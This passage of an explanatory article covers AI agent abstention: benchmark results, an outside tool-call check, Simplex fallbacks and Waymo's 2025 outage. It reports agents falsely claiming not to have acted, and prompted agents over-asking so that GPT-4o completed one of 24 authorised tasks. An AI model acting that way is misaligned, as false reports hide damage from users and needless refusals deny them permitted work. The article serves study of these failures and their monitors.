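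Across tasks that called for abstention, agents succeeded in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action but did not tell the user, which does no direct harm but leaves the user unaware that anything is wrong. In 19.7%, they acted without objecting. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then reported that they had not, or refused after the fact. These runs are the most worrying because a user who believes the message has no reason to try to undo the damage.

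### Stricter prompts and outside checks

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Liu and colleagues added a strict policy telling three models to check each request for gaps and contradictions and refuse if they found any. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40% to 63% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 37% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59% to 51%. It abstained correctly 93% of the time but completed only 56% of the tasks it should have carried out. The researchers wrote the policy knowing which problems the test contained, so a company would probably gain less from this approach. With a single permissive sentence, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56%.

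The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its score. With different software, Opus passed 64% of pairs, the best result in the study. Each score therefore reflects the combination of model, instructions and software.

Two other groups studied the same problem at about the same time. Liu and colleagues describe one study, by Luo, Wen and Wang, which altered existing web, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks became impossible, then measured whether agents stopped and how soon. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tried a remedy that does not depend on the agent's own judgement. A separate program intercepts each call to a tool and makes three checks before letting it through:

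1. Every required detail must be present. "Give Sarah a bonus" fails because it does not give an amount.
2. The program must be able to confirm any fact that the action relies on, such as whether an earlier step worked.
3. The user must have approved this particular action. A second language model judges this from the conversation, without seeing the agent's reasoning, so that text which misleads the agent is less likely to mislead the judge as well.

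If a check fails, the program blocks the call and reports what is missing. It then asks the user, looks again, or hands over to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 in which the user had supplied everything needed. The scenarios involved personnel work and running computer systems. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions stopped, then the share of authorised tasks completed.

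| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of 24 authorised tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The outside check stopped more hazardous actions than the prompt did for all seven models, between 87.5% and 91%, and let most authorised work through. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the similar upper limit across models to scenarios in which the agent refused without calling a tool, so the check never ran. If so, some of the cases that the check did not stop caused no harm.

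The results favour the outside check because the hazards were exactly the three kinds it looks for and somebody had already listed every tool's requirements. Listing them is manageable for a payroll agent with a handful of tools but laborious for an agent with hundreds. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one moves the second figure by 4 points, but the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be due to chance.

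The check might still have allowed the cancellation, because the user did ask the agent to cancel the flight and a judge could reasonably count that as approval. A rule about order would have helped, requiring the agent to find the new seat first, hold it if possible, and cancel the old one last.

### Guessing at facts

Newer figures are available for a simpler kind of abstention, declining to answer a question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on 3,000 factual questions with open answers, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

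Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%. A model with a high rate can still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves about 9 unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right), although only about 13% of its full answers are wrong. A much less accurate model that usually abstained instead of answering wrongly could have a far lower rate and be less useful.

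These figures measure question answering rather than action. A wrong answer changes nothing until someone relies on it, and answering a question doesn't require the model to notice a problem halfway through a task. In AgentAbstain, many agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway, which a test of factual knowledge cannot detect. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stop before making a doubtful payment.

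### When doing nothing is unsafe

An agent can abstain from making a payment by leaving the money where it is, but a drone that stops its motors falls. A machine like the drone has to abstain by switching to another behaviour, and someone has to make sure in advance that that behaviour works.

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a standard way to give a machine a safe fallback. A complex controller, which today might be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine's state is within a certain region. A monitor measures the state at short intervals and switches to the simple controller before the machine can leave that region.

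Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for the edge of a loading dock at 2 metres a second. Its simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, and needs 1 metre to stop the robot. The monitor has to take over before the edge is 1 metre away, because it checks only every tenth of a second and the complex controller might accelerate towards the edge between checks. If the robot's maximum acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, it could cover another 0.21 metres in that time and reach 2.1 metres a second, from which it needs 1.10 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over as soon as the edge is less than about 1.31 metres away.

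The calculation assumes that the neural network will behave as badly as the motors allow, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. Simplex switches controllers, whereas a predictive safety filter vets each proposed action. Engineers also need a rule for switching back, such as requiring a larger distance from the edge, or the robot may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

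The proof covers only the conditions engineers include in it. If both controllers use the same camera to detect the edge and the camera misses it, the monitor will not step in. The simple controller must also have somewhere safe to take the machine, and the monitor must act while the machine can still get there.

The outside check on a software agent can be seen as a monitor with a simple controller that only withholds the agent's next call. If the agent is changing a user's flight, this works before it cancels the original booking. Withholding the next call after the cancellation but before the rebooking leaves the user without a flight, so the monitor's last chance to intervene safely is before the first irreversible step.

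### Where a driverless car can stop

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a car's *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. If the car needs a driver on standby, that driver may have to bring it to this condition, while a fully driverless taxi has to reach it by itself.

The safest way for a self-driving car to stop depends on what has gone wrong. It can brake in its lane almost at once, even with damaged sensors, but it may then be hit from behind or block the road. Pulling over is usually better for everyone else, but the car has to find a space and change lanes to reach it. Driving back to a depot is better still, but nearly everything has to work. A car that keeps driving too long with a worsening fault can lose the ability to return to a depot, and then the ability to pull over.

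The car can also ask for help by sending a description of its situation to a person in a remote centre, who confirms or corrects its planned action. This resembles KnowNo's request about the two bowls, except that a kitchen robot can wait indefinitely for an answer. A car waiting at a junction is already obstructing traffic, and if it stops in the middle, it has not reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense.

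### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation tested this arrangement. The fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out across the city, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask for a confirmation check first, according to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage that day. However, the outage also caused a spike in requests, and Waymo acknowledges that the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

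Fortune describes videos of cars during those delays. Some stopped abruptly at dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of a junction, so that drivers had to swerve around them. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo says the main causes of the gridlock were the scale of the outage and the number of failed lights, which is plausible, as police had to direct traffic by hand. The company did not publish how many cars asked for help, how long they waited or how many blocked a road, so outsiders cannot work out how much it was to blame.

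Waymo paused the service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

### Why the requests came all at once

An example shows why a help centre that works well every day can fail like this. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, independently of the others. The centre will receive about 10 requests a minute. It will receive more than 20 less than once every 500 minutes on average, so having enough staff to answer 20 a minute will seem generous.

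If a power cut raises the rate to 40 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the latest to ask will wait another half an hour for an answer. Twice as many staff could just about keep up, but not in a larger outage. The requests surge because one power cut affects many cars at once, much as a shared flaw can make the members of an ensemble fail together.

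The wait also makes asking less worthwhile, so a car needs less confidence before it should go ahead alone. Waymo set up its confirmation checks early on, out of caution, when it had few cars and answers presumably came quickly. The checks also worked in smaller outages. In December, a car that stopped to ask could block the street, so if it was fairly confident of its turn, it would often have done better to go.

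Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively", and has promised better emergency procedures. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the software update was on its way to the whole fleet. The outage information should shorten the queue for human help, because hundreds of cars would otherwise each send a separate request. But if the information is wrong, or the cars assess these junctions less accurately than Waymo believes, the whole fleet will make the same mistake.

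Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, who study automated vehicle safety, wanted more than a software update. They argued in Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. Waymo's fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles across five areas, according to a copy of the story at LexisNexis (2025). Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a real problem. It could cut the power and the mobile network together, and then a car could not request help or receive an instruction to park, so it would have to choose a safe place by itself.

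### What the driving record can show

Waymo's account of the outage cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. That much driving can support a comparison with human drivers, at least for the more common kinds of crash. But the results reflect the combined effect of the cars' sensors, their predictions of other road users, their driving policy, the remote staff, the fallback stops and the choice of where and when to operate. To measure what the confirmation checks contribute, Waymo would have to compare similar junctions with and without them.

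A crash rate also leaves out most of what went wrong in December. A taxi that stops in a junction and delays an ambulance may never hit another vehicle. City-wide outages are also so rare that even very poor performance during one would hardly change an average over 100 million miles.

The figure of 7,000 dark signals is more relevant, but Waymo does not say what it counts as a successful crossing. Even if none of the crossings led to a crash, the true risk could be as high as about one in 2,300 per crossing, the usual 95% upper limit after 7,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a fleet that crossed 7,000 dark signals in a day would have about three crashes on average. The true risk may be much lower, but 7,000 crossings are too few to show that.

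### Planning for a question that nobody answers

An agent that can ask for help needs a deadline for the answer and a safe fallback if the deadline passes. This is easy for an invoice agent, because an unpaid invoice can wait in a queue until Monday. A self-driving car should ask before it enters a junction, while it can still pull over, and park by itself if no answer comes. A travel-booking agent should ask before it cancels a flight.

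Operators can also get more answers from the same staff. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want an agent to name the missing detail whenever it pauses and state what it will do once it has it. If that cuts the time a person needs from 30 seconds to 15, the centre can handle twice as many requests. They also cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation weakens the skills and attention people need when it fails. A clerk who approves 500 correct payments in a row may not read the next one closely, so unnecessary questions can make reviewers less careful as well as take up their time.

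The number of people needed depends on the worst event affecting many cars at once that the operator intends to survive. No realistic staff could answer every car in a large city after an earthquake, so beyond some point the operator has to rely on the fallback alone. The operator can test the fallback by simulating a city-wide failure in which no one replies and counting how many cars end up somewhere safe.
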